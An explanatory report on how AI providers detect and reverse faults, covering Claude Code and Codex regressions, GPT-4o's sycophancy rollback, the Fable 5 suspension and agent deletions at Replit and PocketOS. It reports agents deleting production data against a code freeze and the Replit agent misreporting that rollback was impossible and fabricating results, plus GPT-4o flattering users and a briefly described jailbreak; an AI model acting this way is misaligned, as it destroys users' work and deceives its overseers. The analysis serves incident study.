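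This is the main argument for tagging every request with the server that answered it, the build (the exact version of the serving software) and the settings in force. In the example, 7,500 tagged requests would include about 60 from the faulty servers. The operator could grade those and 60 others instead of more than a million. The tags contain no conversation text, so engineers can count failures by server without reading what anyone wrote, as long as software or users identify the failures.

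An operator who doesn't know which group is faulty has to check many groups, which produces false alarms. With 100 healthy groups and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, about five would look faulty by chance. Cutting that risk to 0.05% raises the sample needed per group from 60 messages to about 140, or 14,000 for all 100 groups, which is still a small fraction of 556,000. Because of sticky routing, messages from one conversation share a server as well as a user and a subject, so 60 of them provide much less evidence than messages from 60 conversations.

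### Following one complaint to one machine

Request tracing uses these tags. The service gives each request an identifier when it arrives, and every layer of software records that identifier and the steps the layer performed. An engineer who receives a complaint can then look up the route the request took.

OpenAI built tools to find such faults in October 2025, when users complained that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with the Codex team, 2025) describes a new feedback command that tied each complaint to a conversation and to the exact hardware that had run it. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware, found slight problems with some older machines and removed those machines.

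One bug made the model switch languages mid-answer. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions and came from software that forces the output into a fixed format. Claude had shown a very similar symptom two months earlier because of a wrong setting on its TPU servers, so engineers would not have found the cause from the symptom alone.

The Codex team also removed over 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of software on for some users, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow about 10¹⁸ combinations, far more than anyone can test. Tibo reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, and the team blames a mixture of small bugs and gradual shifts in behaviour. For example, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary in a growing share of sessions, and evaluations confirmed that its performance fell as these summaries accumulated.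 Tracing can show that a machine is healthy, but it helps less when a decline has some other cause.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The complaints about Claude in 2026 concerned Claude Code and two products built on the same software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces them to three changes, none of which altered the models' weights. The API, which other software uses to call the models directly, was unaffected.

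Anthropic made the first change deliberately on 4 March, when it lowered Claude Code's default effort, which sets how long the model reasons, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model had been slightly less intelligent at medium effort, but waits were much shorter. Anthropic told users about the change and made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default and many complained. Anthropic made high effort the default again on 7 April.

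The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour away. By then the server had discarded its saved work on the conversation and would have to reprocess the whole history, so shortening it would save time and money. Because of the bug, the software also cleared the reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly forgot why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

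The bug probably also used up people's allowances faster, which some had complained about. A server can reuse its earlier work only while the earlier text stays the same, and each deletion changed that text. Suppose a conversation holds 200,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000. Over 20 turns, the server would normally process about 40,000 tokens, but if it had to start again each turn, it would process more than 4 million. Counting reused tokens in resumed sessions might therefore have exposed the bug before anyone judged the quality of the answers.

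Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's staff. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The change that caused the bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic later had two models review the same code, with related code for context, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This comparison covered one known bug, with no count of false alarms, so it is weak evidence of how useful such reviews would be in routine use.

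On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

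A drop of this size is easy to miss. If a model's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, an evaluation would need about 2,900 tasks per group to detect the drop reliably, according to the formula above. With 500 per group, it would detect the drop only about a fifth of the time.

An operator can do better by giving both versions the same tasks. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, propose comparing the two results on each task instead of the two totals. Suppose an old version solves 900 of 1,000 tasks and a new one solves 880. If those were separate sets of tasks, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. But suppose the tasks are the same, and the new version fails 40 that the old one solved and solves 20 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, those 60 disagreements should split about evenly, and the test statistic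 is

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) ≈ 6.7.

A value this high arises by chance only about 1% of the time. The versions agree on the other 940 tasks, which add only noise to the first comparison.

### What the 2025 remedies missed

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality checks on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without exposing users' conversations. In 2026, it said it could confirm straight away that the API and the inference software were sound. If that was right, the new checks had probably helped. But they could not easily catch changes in Claude Code. A test that sends standard prompts to the API doesn't use Claude Code's default effort setting or system prompt, and doesn't leave a session idle for an hour. Running the same tasks through both the API and Claude Code would have been a better test, because different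 results would suggest that the fault was in Claude Code.

The tools for following up complaints evidently fell short. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026 but, as in 2025, found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Some users had better records. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited to editing first. The symptoms she reported fit Anthropic's account, though a comparison over time can't separate the effects of the three changes from the effects of changes in the work.

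Anthropic lowered the default effort even though its tests had already detected a small loss of intelligence, so better evaluations would not have prevented the change. The company misjudged how much quality its users would give up for speed. Some users doubted that speed was the motive, and Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reports speculation that Anthropic was trying to save money. The postmortem neither proves nor rules this out.

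Anthropic's new promises address the 2026 failures more directly. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, as OpenAI had required of its own employees the previous October. Engineers will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. Any change that might reduce a model's intelligence will go through a soak period and a gradual rollout.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the brevity instruction was still in the system prompt after Anthropic had removed it. The user quotes "short and concise", which doesn't appear in the instruction that Anthropic published, so they may be quoting a different line. If Claude Code displayed the version of its system prompt, users could check.

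### Canary releases and soak periods

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, calls the servers that receive a change the canary and the rest the control. Engineers compare the two before deciding whether to continue the release. If the canary receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of its requests, the failure rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point. The canary's small share of traffic limits the harm but also makes the fault hard to see in the overall rate, so engineers have to measure the two groups separately.

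The control matters because usage changes from day to day, and a difference between Sunday's and Monday's results may only reflect how people use the service at weekends. Google also strongly advises against running several canaries at once, since one can disturb the measurements of another. Anthropic's changes overlapped in production in both years. In early April 2026, the lower effort setting and the lost reasoning could both have affected the same Claude Code user.

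Engineers could copy live requests to the new version and discard its answers, so that no user would be exposed to a fault. This would also give them paired results like those Kübler and colleagues recommend. But the operator would have to pay for every copied request twice, and an agent must not repeat a real action.

During a soak period, engineers leave a change in place for a set time before extending it or building on it, so that faults that develop slowly have time to appear. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls this a "bake period" and usually allows a few days, according to its *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. AWS says one of its deployment services moves a set percentage of traffic to the new version, then the rest, and monitors alarms during the bake time. This works well for crashes and delays, but a decline in answer quality won't trigger an alarm unless the operator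 has built one for it.

Running a canary for longer helps little unless engineers separate the affected sessions from the rest. Suppose 5,000 Claude Code sessions a day run in a canary group, 2% of them resume after an hour's break, and a bug raises the failure rate in those sessions from 10% to 30%. An engineer looking at all sessions together would need about 90,000 of them, or 18 days of data, to detect the bug. With the 100 resumed sessions a day separated out, the engineer could detect it within a day. A canary that lasted under an hour could not have caught Anthropic's bug.

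### Reversing code and settings

Serving code can be harder to roll back than a default setting or a line in a system prompt, because the new version may have changed data that the old one must read. AWS gives the example of an update that starts compressing stored files. The previous version can't open the compressed files, so rolling back causes a new failure.

The solution is to deploy in two steps. Engineers first update every server to read the new format while still writing the old one. After a soak period, they have the servers write the new format. If something then goes wrong, they can undo the second step, and the servers can still read everything. AWS also rehearses the sequence in a test environment, upgrading half the machines, then all of them, and then rolling back.

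Reversing the most recent change is not always enough. If Anthropic had undone the load-balancing change of 29 August, far fewer requests would have gone to the wrong servers, but the original routing error would have remained. Complaints would have fallen, and engineers might well have stopped looking for the cause. An old workaround can also hide a fault other than the one it was added for, as happened with the compiler fault. Engineers can check for this by testing the service with and without the workaround before removing it.

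A fix in Claude Code itself also has to reach the program on each user's computer. A rollback does not repair the code that Claude wrote while it was working badly, which stays in customers' projects until someone checks it.

### What customers can detect

Customers can watch for changes in a model without access to the servers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* treats this as a statistical test of whether a model is still the one the customer first measured, and includes new system prompts and number formats among the possible changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap version: request a single token every hour and compare the probabilities the model gives to the candidate tokens over time. In more than four months of monitoring 189 services from ten providers, this method flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the providers. Nobody confirmed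 these changes, and a changed model isn't necessarily a worse one.

This method would be poor at catching Anthropic's first fault. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, an hourly test would reach the wrong servers about once in five days, so most of the 24-result blocks that the method compares would contain no results from those servers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise finds that the power of its test depends on the share of answers that come from an altered model. It adds that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the proper model, so tests should resemble ordinary requests.

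Customers also can't tell from the answers alone whether a decline is accidental. Anthropic denied in both postmortems that it ever reduced quality on purpose, but that denial now needs qualifying. Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company acknowledged it had placed hidden limits on some requests about language-model research when it launched Fable 5 in June. The limits could change Claude's answers without the user knowing why. Anthropic withdrew them after two days and has said it will notify users when it blocks a request or sends it to another model.

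## Replacing or withdrawing a released model: GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5

Restoring earlier code or settings, as Anthropic did after those faults, doesn't help when the problem is the model itself, so the operator has to bring back an earlier model or withdraw the current one. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o because an update had caused the model to flatter ChatGPT's users. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch, and the model was unavailable for about 18 days.

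### Five days in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledges that this raised concerns about users' mental health and emotional reliance on the model.

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and read feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began moving all traffic back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for nearly five days.

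A new system prompt takes effect quickly because the same weights keep running, but it can only counteract a tendency that training built in. OpenAI says the prompt change removed much of the harm. Restoring the old weights removes the tendency, and OpenAI did so gradually to keep the service stable. If it moved traffic at a steady rate, about half the conversations in those 24 hours still went to the faulty model, so Sunday's prompt change was worth making even with a full rollback about to start.

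### How flattery passed the tests

After a model's initial training, OpenAI fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, with several reward signals scoring each answer. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the result depends on how each is weighted.

The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

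A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main signal gives a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.95. If user approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, then

candid score = 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering score = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.95*w*.

The two are equal when *w* is 0.4. If the effective weight of approval starts at zero and three changes each raise it by 0.15, any two of them bring it to 0.30, which leaves the candid answer ahead. All three bring it to 0.45, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, so this example illustrates the explanation but does not confirm it.

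Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results on behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of that process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while sycophancy put ordinary users at risk through responses they liked.

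OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their feedback and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the update. Anthropic's routing fault was hard to see because it affected so few requests, but OpenAI's test would have missed the flattery even with more users, because flattery improved the results. If flattery raises the share of approving votes from 80% to 82%, a larger test only makes the company more confident that the update is an improvement. The test was also a poor independent check, because training had already used the same kind of vote as a reward.

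A more direct test would be to show the model the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a rival's, and compare its two assessments.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they didn't mention sycophancy and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update. It now calls that the wrong decision and says problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates first.

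The testers' doubts may have seemed less decisive at the time than they do in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about versions that turned out well. Without that figure, we can't tell how many good updates the new rule would delay.

OpenAI had not announced the update either, because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even small updates and to list their known limitations.

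### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 because of a US government order, not because it had judged the model faulty. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted form of the same model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it suspended both models for everyone.

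Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) quotes an administration official who said the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Reuters (2026), which saw the letter, reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

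The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same problems to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and at least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

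These tests are good evidence that the demonstration gave an attacker little that was new, but weaker evidence that the method was harmless, because Anthropic ran the tests itself and the method might have produced more on a harder target. The official who spoke to Axios described a jailbreak of Mythos, while Anthropic describes one of Fable. This difference matters less because a bypass that removed all of Fable's safeguards would give its user roughly the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic says nobody had found such a bypass.

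### Switching off on other companies' services

Anthropic's status page announced the suspension at 00:50 UTC on 13 June, about three and a half hours after the order arrived, according to IsDown's copy of the notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). All other Claude models remained available.

Several other companies offered Fable 5, and each had to remove it from its own service. AWS posted a notice about half an hour after Anthropic's. In it, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions (reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). GitHub (2026) suspended the model throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and pointed users to the remaining Claude models. Google Cloud had offered Fable 5 since launch day (Gerstenhaber, *Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic later listed Google Cloud, AWS and Microsoft Foundry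 among the services where it still had to restore access.

GitHub's rival GitLab still listed Fable after the model became unavailable. Anyone who selected it got an error until engineers removed it from the company's services, according to GitLab's incident record, *Duo* (2026). Users then had to choose another model themselves. Notion, a workplace software company, instead switched automated agents from Fable to Opus 4.8, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026).

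Notion's approach keeps unattended agents working, such as those that run overnight. But the replacement model may handle a task differently, and an owner who misses the notice won't know to check the results. An error interrupts the work but makes the change obvious. A customer could get most of the benefits of both approaches by letting routine agents switch automatically and stopping those that can make hard-to-reverse changes.

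### The same model with another filter

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored that model to a group of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to return to the cloud companies' services later.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that Anthropic had added a classifier to block the method in Amazon's report and did not change the core model. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as with Fable's earlier cybersecurity filter. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported method more than 99% of the time, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. It concedes that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging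 requests more often.

Some users thought Fable had come back weaker. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, a group that runs coding benchmarks, saw Fable's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the drop on requests going to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified the result. If the score is an average over tasks, and Fable did as well as before on the tasks it still received, the classifier must have diverted about 70% of them if Opus 4.8 scored zero on every one, and more if it solved any. That is possible on a test full of code that looks like vulnerability research, but such a test would be a poor guide to everyday use.

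The dispute was largely about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic argued that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every current safeguard is vulnerable to some. It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it.

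The Amazon method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on the second. But asking a model to fix a codebase takes little skill and is easy to think of, so the method could score high on the other two. The overall rating would depend on how the companies combine the scores. If they averaged them, ease of use could make up for a lack of new ability, but if they multiplied them, a jailbreak that added no new ability would rate zero however easy it was. Anthropic has not said which it prefers.

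### Measures short of a shutdown

The government's order applied to one group of users, but Anthropic shut the model down for everyone because it could not tell which users belonged to that group. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of measures that a developer can combine. The right-hand column of the table below gives the main practical requirement for each.

| Measure | Examples | What the developer needs |
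|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block individuals or groups, or keep access only for an approved list | Reliable identification of users |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts, calls to other software, end users or applications | Metering for each account |
| Restrict abilities or features | Shorten the context window, reset long sessions, stop customers fine-tuning the model, filter outputs, limit autonomy | A setting or filter that matches the danger |
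| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, limit tools, offer versions built for one task | Knowledge of what customers do with the model |
| Shut down | Withdraw one or more versions, cut the power, destroy the model, or bar its return until an independent review | Something for customers to fall back on |

Anthropic eventually used two of the milder measures, restoring Mythos 5 through an approved list and Fable 5 with a filter. An approved list would not have been enough on 12 June, because the original order also covered foreign employees of American organisations. The letter of 26 June had to exempt the trusted partners' foreign staff explicitly.

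Limiting a model to a list of approved customers can also fail, because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined cases, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat another company's filters. That company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but withdraws it from everyone when it realises this risk.

The framework lets software trigger some measures automatically, which is useful when a fault spreads faster than people can respond. But a badly chosen trigger can act too late. In another imagined case, a model hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power, and an automatic limit suspends most access when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. At first 15% of answers are wrong, but people see only a tenth of these, because software receives the rest. Even if everyone who saw a bad answer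 marked it, the marks would amount to only 1.5% of all answers, and they would not reach 3% until 30% of answers were wrong. A better trigger would count marks as a share of the answers people see. Neither trigger would have detected the problem with the GPT-4o update, because users tended to mark it as good.

### What a return to an earlier version requires

Storing an old model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one disk. Keeping the model ready to serve costs more, because it needs serving software that still supports it and classifiers or probes fitted to it.

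Customers can lose access to older versions sooner than they expect. GitHub's *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex deprecated* (2026) announced the removal of two OpenAI models from most of Copilot on 5 June, a week before the Fable suspension. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave customers eleven days' notice of another removal, on 29 June, while Fable was still unavailable. When Fable was suspended, GitHub listed Sonnet 4.6 among the models still available to Copilot users. By the end of July, GitHub (2026) planned to remove Sonnet 4.6 on 1 September for everyone except individual subscribers on annual plans. The developers may still have the weights of these models, but customers can't fall back on a model that their supplier no longer offers.

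GitHub also warns that a company's administrators may have to switch on the replacement model themselves. If they haven't, their team has no immediate fallback, even if the older model is running well.

A company that has the old weights may still be unable to switch at once, because it also needs spare servers. Suppose a model runs on 1,000 servers and the company has another 50 free. Engineers can load the earlier version onto the 50, move 5% of the traffic there, and then reuse the 50 servers this frees. Moving all the traffic takes 20 steps, or 20 hours if each step takes an hour. With 200 spare servers, it would take five hours. OpenAI doesn't say whether a shortage of servers contributed to its 24-hour rollback.

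A withdrawal can also overload the model that takes over. If Fable had handled 20% of requests and Opus 4.8 another 30%, moving all of Fable's traffic to Opus 4.8 would have increased its load by two thirds. Opus 4.8 had problems after the suspension. IsDown's incident list (2026) shows errors starting just over an hour after the notice, and its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about 10% of Opus 4.8 requests failed during an incident on 16 June. Neither page gives Fable's displaced traffic as the cause. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) describes similar trouble on 6 June, before Fable was released, so the extra load is only one possible explanation.

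Customers' prompts and tools also have to work with the older fallback model. An agent built for Fable may rely on a longer context window or on the model's ability to plan many steps ahead. Customers can check compatibility by running their main tasks on the fallback every few weeks and confirming that it still writes tool calls in the right format.

The terms of service may also differ between models. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covered Fable but not Opus 4.8. Moving customers from Fable to Opus 4.8 therefore caused no privacy problem, but automatically switching them from Opus 4.8 to Fable would break a promise to any customer who had not accepted the new terms.

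O'Brien and colleagues also want a written plan that states who can order the change and who takes over if senior staff are unavailable. In their case about the model that hijacks requests, the chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team shuts the model down before dawn, as the plan permits. OpenAI doesn't name anyone who approved the GPT-4o update or ordered its withdrawal in its account, so it's unclear whether the decision had to wait for a particular person.

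Someone also has to decide when to restart a model, and the best person may not be the one who stopped it. O'Brien and colleagues cite the COVID-19 vaccine trials as an example. A company could pause a trial after a participant fell ill, but an independent safety board investigated and regulators reviewed its recommendation before the trial resumed. OpenAI decided for itself when to restore access to the long-running research model it had paused. Anthropic could not make that decision alone for Fable, because the government had to lift its order first.

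### Dependence on a withdrawn model

Fable had been available for only three days, so few customers can have built much that depended on it. GitLab gave its incident the third level of severity, and Notion listed the suspension as minor in its status record. The same order a year after launch would have been far more disruptive. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

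They therefore want developers to contact safety-critical customers first and help them switch to another system. A general announcement and an email may be enough for individual subscribers. If a contract guarantees that a model will be available 99.9% of the time, withdrawing it for 18 days far exceeds the allowed downtime, and the cost of compensation could push the developer to bring back a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that contracts exempt safety withdrawals from such guarantees and set clear terms for refunds.

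Such an exception could also protect a company that withdraws a model for other reasons but claims it did so for safety. Customers could reasonably ask for some evidence of the safety problem, or for an outside party to confirm it, before giving up their compensation.

Competition also discourages companies from withdrawing models. A customer who loses access can move to a rival the same day, and a company that withdraws its model when others don't may lose business to one that accepts more risk. O'Brien and colleagues think regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be necessary to make developers willing to act.

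### Copies that the developer doesn't control

GitLab and Notion send requests to a model that runs elsewhere, so they lose access as soon as the host cuts it off. AWS runs Claude in its own data centres and controls its customers' access there, so Anthropic had to ask AWS to cut off that access. The withdrawal was complete only once the slowest partner had acted. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a record of every organisation that hosts a model or holds its weights, and to agree with them beforehand on how to withdraw it. Regular drills would test whether a partner can respond within minutes on a Friday night.

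A developer that has published a model's weights can delete the files from its own website and ask hosting sites and cloud companies to do the same. But anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep running the model offline and give copies to others. If 100,000 people had copies and 99.9% complied with a recall, 100 people would still have the files, and any one of them could supply everyone else.

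A developer can publish a corrected version of a downloadable model, but people who want the dangerous version won't install it. The remedies that OpenAI and Anthropic used, a new system prompt and an added classifier, would be no more effective. They work because they run on the company's servers, and someone running a downloaded model can leave them out. The same is true of a closed model that is stolen or leaked.

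The developer of an open model therefore has to do much of the work before publication that the developer of a hosted model can still do after release. For example, it could offer the model only through its own servers for several months, then publish the weights if no serious problem appears. This trial period would not reveal dangers that emerge only when people retrain the model or connect it to new tools.

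Withdrawing a model is also less effective when other models can do the same work. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests. Suspending Fable did nothing to keep Kimi's abilities from foreign intelligence services.

### Powers to withdraw and duties to report

The Fable order used export law in a new way. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's two legal grounds. The first is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when exports might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

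The law firm found several weaknesses in the government's case. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also counted remote use of a model as an export, although its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that remote use of cloud software was not one. The November rule on rented computing power came five months after the order. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners everywhere.

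Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also called this use of export law unprecedented, and *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Rep. Liccardo's office, raised questions about what it meant for other AI companies. The department lifted the controls after 18 days. Anthropic complied while they were in force, but that doesn't settle whether they were lawful.

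Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence. An executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation on testing models. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to notify it of significant jailbreaks, but these are one company's commitments.

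US law already requires hospitals and financial firms to have plans for security incidents, and nuclear and chemical plants to submit emergency or security plans to the government. O'Brien and colleagues proposed similar duties for AI developers in 2023, and some have since become law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers actual harm and models that deceive their developers, so a jailbreak that has hurt nobody would probably fall outside it. The act has no provision for ordering a developer to withdraw a model.

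Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers that refuse.

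## Undoing what an agent has done: the Replit database deletion

Withdrawing a model prevents further damage but does not undo the damage it has already done. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a service for building and hosting software, deleted a customer's live database. It then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data.

### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an application by telling Replit's agent what he wanted. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the data during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any change to the live system. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned no results, and the loss came to 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

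Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a 20 July post, reproduced by NDTV, that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the live application uses. He called this unacceptable and promised a refund and a postmortem. He didn't say in the post how many records were lost, so that figure comes from SaaStr's account.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent still had direct access to the production database. Removing its write permission would have blocked the commands whether or not the agent followed the instruction.

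The agent also produced fake data and test results and claimed that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked and Lemkin got his data back. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the agent's claim as incorrect and as a cause of delay. Anyone who loses data this way should check the platform's backup records before believing the agent.

Replit began separating development from production databases that weekend. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that new apps start with a clean production database, while changes made during development go to a separate one. The developer then moves them into production by hand. Under this setup, Lemkin's agent would have deleted development data. A developer can still approve a harmful change and move it into production.

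According to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), Replit also introduced automatic checkpoints of entire projects and made the agent better at consulting documentation before it answers, which might have prevented the false claim about rollback. The company also planned a chat-only mode in which users could discuss changes without the agent making any.

Users still have to know which recovery tool to use. Replit warns that rolling back a project leaves its database unchanged by default. If the code returns to Monday's version and the database stays at Wednesday's, the code may query a column that the agent has since renamed. Users have to restore production databases separately, and Replit's *Data recovery* gives customers on its Core plan seven days of history. That would have been more than enough for Lemkin, but too short for an incident like the intrusion of OpenAI's agent into the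 Medicare portal, which OpenAI took 54 days to discover.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, lost its production database and all its volume-level backups. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a coding agent deleted them with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

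The error began in staging, a test version of the service. It reached production because the agent's access token had broad permissions, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. Railway's software did not require confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. Crane blamed these arrangements more than the model. Weber, Wada and colleagues had already warned in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (2012) that a few wrong requests could easily delete a production disk volume.

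PocketOS started rebuilding its records by hand. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), Railway eventually recovered the data. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion. If so, PocketOS spent much of the outage without help from someone who could restore the data.

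Both agents had access to live data that they should not have been able to change. Lemkin could recover his data because the agent's commands had not destroyed the earlier version. PocketOS had backups, but the agent's token could delete them too, so the company depended on its provider for recovery.

### Ways to make a change reversible

A snapshot records the state of a database or disk at one moment. Making a full copy each time would take a lot of storage, so many systems use copy-on-write, which keeps the old version of a piece of data only when that data changes. If a 100-gigabyte database changes by 1 gigabyte a day, seven full daily copies take up 700 gigabytes, while the old versions of the changed data take up about 7 gigabytes.

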